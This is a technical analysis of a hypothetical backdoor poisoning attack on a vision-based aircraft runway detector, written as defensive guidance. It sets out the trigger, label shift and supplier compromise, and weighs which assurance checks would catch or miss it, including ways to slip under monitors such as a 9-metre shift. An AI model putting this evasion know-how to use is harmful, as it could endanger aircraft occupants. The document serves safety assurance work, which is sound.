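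Developers can train similar systems on public data such as *LARD*, which consists mostly of synthetic images, with some hand-labelled frames from real landings. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) expanded it to about 110,000 images of 260 airports, drawn from three mapping services and two flight simulators. It uses half the airports for training and half for testing, so a model cannot do well by memorising particular runways.

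Software labels these images from the camera's position and the coordinates of the runway corners. The available coordinates were often several metres off, so Bougacha and colleagues corrected them with a detector trained on 500 hand-labelled images. Automatic labelling leaves fewer opportunities to tamper with individual labels, but an attacker who poisoned those 500 images might corrupt labels throughout the dataset.

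### The 400 poisoned images

Suppose a company trains a similar system on 200,000 images, 10,000 of which come from one supplier. An intruder on the supplier's server has altered 400 of that supplier's images, or 0.2% of the whole dataset. Each altered image shows a rare marking on the ground near the runway, and its label places all four runway corners 20 metres too far to the right. A model that learns this pattern works normally until the marking appears in an image, then guides the aircraft towards a line 20 metres right of the centreline, which is almost at the edge of a runway 45 metres wide.

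The case assumes that the attack works, although it might fail, as some attacks on road-sign detectors did. It also assumes that EASA applies its concept paper through a special condition, because aviation has no established certification process for AI-based systems (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*).

### Supplier checks and label review

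To meet its binding duties under Part-IS, the company might require its supplier to sign each delivery digitally and report break-ins promptly. The signatures would not help here, because the supplier signed the images after the intruder had changed them. A report would help, but the supplier could send one only if it had noticed the intruder.

According to EASA, Daedalean avoided much of this risk by collecting its own data and storing it with checksums on its own computers. The remaining risks are dishonest employees and intruders in its network.

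The company can next catch the poisoned images during label review. In EASA's example, reviewers check a sample of labels, following an international standard for quality inspection, and compare them with other data sources. If the company checks 500 images chosen at random from all 200,000, it has a 63% chance of drawing at least one poisoned image. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,500 images. But 4% of this supplier's images are poisoned, so a random sample of only 75 from its delivery gives the same 95% chance. The company should therefore sample each supplier separately.

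Reviewers must also notice the error. In an image like those in LARD 2.0, a shift of 20 metres seen from 3 kilometres away is about 6 pixels, and a 45-metre runway is about 13 pixels wide. A careful reviewer would probably spot that shift but might miss one of 5 metres, which would be less than 2 pixels. Reviewers might also assume the few bad labels they found were honest mistakes, correct them, and accept the rest of the delivery. They would learn more by checking whether the errors all point the same way or occur beside the same object.

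If the company has a reliable record of where the camera was, software could check every image automatically by calculating where the corners should appear and comparing those positions with the labels. This would expose all 400 images, unless the intruder had also altered the recorded camera positions. The check would miss a clean-label attack, because its labels are correct.

### What accuracy tests would miss

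In EASA's example, a separate group prepares the test data, and nobody labels them until testing begins. This keeps the supplier's poison out of the test set, so the results for ordinary approaches are trustworthy. But it also means the test images probably don't contain the trigger.

Suppose the marking appears by chance in one approach image in 100,000. The probability that a random test set of 20,000 images contains none is

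(1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82

So the test includes no marked images about 82% of the time. Otherwise it usually includes just one, and a single error among 20,000 would look like an ordinary mistake.

This calculation is too optimistic if the images come from real flights. A camera takes many pictures during an approach, and the marking may be in most of them or in none, so the calculation should count approaches instead of images. The table assumes that one approach in 100,000 passes the marking.

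| Test | Separate approaches | Chance of including the marking |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 images, each from a different approach | 20,000 | 18% |
| 300,000 images, each from a different approach | 300,000 | 95% |
| 20,000 images, 100 from each approach | 200 | 0.2% |
| Flight tests as extensive as Daedalean's | 18 | 0.02% |

Checks on how well the data cover operating conditions would not help either. EASA's example lists conditions such as altitude, distance, weather and brightness, and a dataset can cover all of these thoroughly without including every marking that might be on the ground.

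EASA's example also includes training the model repeatedly on different subsets of the data, to show that no small part of it has a large influence on the model. Comparing the models' overall accuracy would not reveal the backdoor, which barely affects results on ordinary images. The test would be much more useful if the company also trained a model without the supplier's images and then ran it on them. On the 400 poisoned images, that model's answers would differ from the labels by about 20 metres, always in the same direction. This takes one extra training run per supplier.

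*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) observes that assuring a neural network often means testing it on held-out data. It proposes also monitoring the network's internal features, although no one can yet fully explain such a network. This monitoring might show that the network responds strongly to a marking beside the runway, but probably only when the marking is in view.

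### The security risk assessment and the trigger test

The company then carries out the security risk assessment described in the non-binding AMC 20-42. The company lists the image supplier as a route of attack and misleading guidance as a possible result. EASA says failures of this landing system could be as severe as "hazardous", the second most severe category.

The assessment covers the design and its risks, not individual pictures, so it will not find the 400 images. It can still lead the company to sample the supplier's data more heavily or add an independent check on the model. If the assessor decides that poisoning is too difficult to be a realistic threat, the company may do neither.

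STRIP, the test EASA suggests, would probably miss this backdoor, because the trigger moves the detector's answer 20 metres from wherever the runway appears to be, rather than forcing the same answer every time. When the tester blends in other runway images, the predicted corners may vary as much as they would without the trigger.

The company could instead paste possible triggers onto clean test images and see whether the predicted corners move. Good candidates include objects that appear in only a few hundred training images, mostly from one supplier. Testing 1,000 markings on 100 images each takes 100,000 runs, or about 17 minutes at 10 milliseconds per run. This test would probably expose the marking in this case, but not a trigger that the attacker had kept out of the training images, as in *Sleeper Agent*.

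EASA's example also uses saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the network's answer. A map of a marked image might highlight the marking and help explain a strange result, but maps of clean images would show nothing wrong.

### Why a second network gives little protection

Normally, a component that could cause a hazardous failure by itself must meet assurance level B, and EASA does not yet accept machine learning at that level. The company would therefore probably need independent protection elsewhere in the system. It might be tempted to add a second network with a different architecture and compare the two outputs.

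Suppose each network gives dangerously wrong guidance on one approach in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same approach only once in a million. But both learned from the same 200,000 images, including the 400 poisoned ones. If each responds to the marking on 90% of the approaches where it appears, both respond on at least 80% of them. Both then make the same 20-metre error, so software that compares their outputs finds no disagreement. The one-in-a-million figure does not apply if an attacker can put the marking beside a runway.

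The two networks could still pass EASA's check for uncorrelated errors, since their small mistakes on ordinary images may well be unrelated. Different architectures offer some protection against clean-label poison that the attacker prepared for one network, but much less against wrong labels, which teach any network the same mistake.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes another check, a monitor that tests whether the points found by the network are consistent with the runway's geometry. If one corner is badly wrong, there may be no aircraft position from which the runway would look like that. But if the errors are perfectly correlated, the points can still fit perfectly, and the monitor cannot detect the fault. The poisoned labels produce such errors by moving all four corners together, so the points match a plausible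 but wrong aircraft position.

Even a good fault detector does not show how large an undetected error could be. Satellite navigation systems for aircraft therefore also calculate a *protection level*, a limit that the position error is very unlikely to exceed. According to *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026), camera-based landing systems have lacked such a limit for undetected faults.

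### Comparison with radio and satellite signals

An instrument landing system (ILS) sends radio beams from the ground, and a receiver on the aircraft uses them to measure how far the aircraft is from the approach path. The ILS is not trained on the company's images, so poisoning them cannot affect it. If the camera system guided the aircraft 20 metres off the centreline, the ILS would show the deviation.

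In its example, EASA suggests comparing the camera system's output with ILS and GPS, allowing for the normal errors of each. Suppose a conventional monitor warns the pilot whenever the positions differ by more than 10 metres. It would catch the 20-metre error on the first affected approach, even if nobody knew that a trigger existed. An attacker could avoid the warning by shifting the labels only 9 metres, but the monitor would still have limited the harm, because the aircraft would be more than 13 metres inside the edge of a 45-metre runway.

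When two sources disagree, the monitor may be unable to determine which is wrong. The safe response is to abandon the approach, and the system in EASA's example already has a function that alerts the pilot when this is necessary.

However, many small airfields have no ILS, and jamming can make GPS unavailable while spoofing can make it wrong. A camera system is most useful in these situations. The company could still add a monitor based on inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. This would detect a sudden 20-metre jump when the marking came into view, but not a constant error present from the start. In daylight, the pilot's view of the runway is the best remaining check.

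### Safety nets for networks with few inputs

Developers can test every possible input to some networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) did this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, which tell a pilot how to turn, climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. A table gives the correct advice for each situation, but it needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, and current aircraft computers have only hundreds of megabytes. A neural network can store most of this information in much less space, with some errors.

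A *safety net* corrects those errors in three steps:

1. Developers run the trained network on every situation in the original table.
2. They store each situation the network gets wrong, with the correct answer, in a smaller table.
3. In flight, software checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if the situation is not there.

The combined system gives the correct answer for every situation in the original table. Christensen and colleagues obtained these results:

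| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations tested per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total size, including corrections | 4.8 megabytes | 223 megabytes |

On an ordinary processor, both systems responded in under 0.1 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough because they need to give advice only about once a second.

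Christensen and colleagues did not test poisoning, but their method should be very effective against poison in the network's training data. Any harmful advice the network had learned would show up in the exhaustive comparison, and the smaller table of corrections would fix it, so no trigger could still work on the tested inputs. A badly poisoned network would only need a larger correction table. If an attacker had altered the original table, however, the safety net would reproduce the wrong advice.

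The guarantee also has limits. The software rounds each real situation to the nearest one in the table, which isn't guaranteed to give the best advice for situations in between. The horizontal system assumes that both aircraft always fly at the same fixed speed. A version covering the full requirements for drones would have about 1.2 billion situations for each network.

A safety net cannot protect the runway detector's image networks. The cameras in EASA's example produce colour images of 512 by 512 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per colour. The number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits, and no table lists the correct runway corners for all of them. The company could use a safety net for a later step with a few numerical inputs, such as deciding from position and speed when to warn the pilot. But if the image network's position were 20 metres off, that step would respond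 as if the position were correct.

### Monitoring in service

Suppose the system enters service, its users fly 1,000 approaches a day, and one approach in 100,000 has the marking by chance. An aircraft would then encounter the marking about once every 100 days. If half of all approaches have a reliable ILS or GPS signal for comparison, there is an 84% chance of at least one detectable error in the first year. Service experience could therefore reveal a backdoor that every test had missed.

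This works only if someone investigates the error. EASA suggests using discrepancies between sensors to decide which data to record. The recording should include the camera images, because an engineer who has only the positions would see a 20-metre error but not the marking that caused it.

The model's confidence would probably stay high, as with other backdoors, and a detector for unusual images may miss the marking because the rest of the scene is ordinary. An attacker could also deliberately place the marking beside a small airfield without an ILS, where the first sign of the backdoor could be an accident.

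### Recovery after discovery

If an engineer investigates a 20-metre discrepancy, notices the marking and suspects a backdoor, the company should first tell operators to stop using the system. Pilots can do without it because it is approved only for conditions in which they can see the runway.

Under the EU's binding airworthiness rules, the company must investigate and report a potentially unsafe condition. If the authority confirms one, it decides what operators must do and by when, and orders it in an *airworthiness directive*. The company would probably also have to report the backdoor within 72 hours under Part-IS.

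The company then has to find every affected model. In EASA's example, Daedalean tracks each item from the original data to the trained model, including its source and how it was produced. With such records, the company can trace the marked images to the supplier, then identify every dataset containing the supplier's images and every model trained on them. The search should include models fine-tuned from an affected one and any images that an affected model labelled. The supplier should warn its other customers.

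Deleting only the 400 known images would be risky, because the intruder may have planted a second trigger elsewhere. Unless the company can verify the rest, it should remove all 10,000. These images are only 5% of the data, but they may include most of its pictures of, say, wet runways, so the company must check again that the remaining images cover all the required conditions.

Next, the company should train a new model from scratch, since fine-tuning may leave the backdoor in place. It can test the repair by adding the marking to 300 clean images and running both models on them. The old model should make the 20-metre error on most of the images, which would confirm that the test works. If the new model never makes the error, the company can be about 95% confident that the marking now causes it less than 1% of the time, though the test doesn't cover other triggers.

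The company must also repeat its ordinary tests. Evaluating several models on the same test data can invalidate conclusions about how well they will perform on new data, according to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint study by EASA and Daedalean (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). The company should therefore reserve some test images for a replacement model.

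Finally, the change needs approval. European rules divide design changes into minor and major ones, with closer scrutiny for major changes. EASA says changes to approved AI designs may need new classification criteria. The retrained model might seem to be a minor change because it has the same task and architecture as the old one, but every parameter may be different. Until EASA sets criteria, it would be safer to treat the replacement as a major change. The company could shorten the delay by agreeing on a retraining and testing procedure with EASA before anything goes wrong.

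Pilots can land without the system while they wait. The fully autonomous version that Balduzzi and colleagues considered would have no pilot to take over, so the operator might have to ground the aircraft or restrict it to airports with another approved landing aid.
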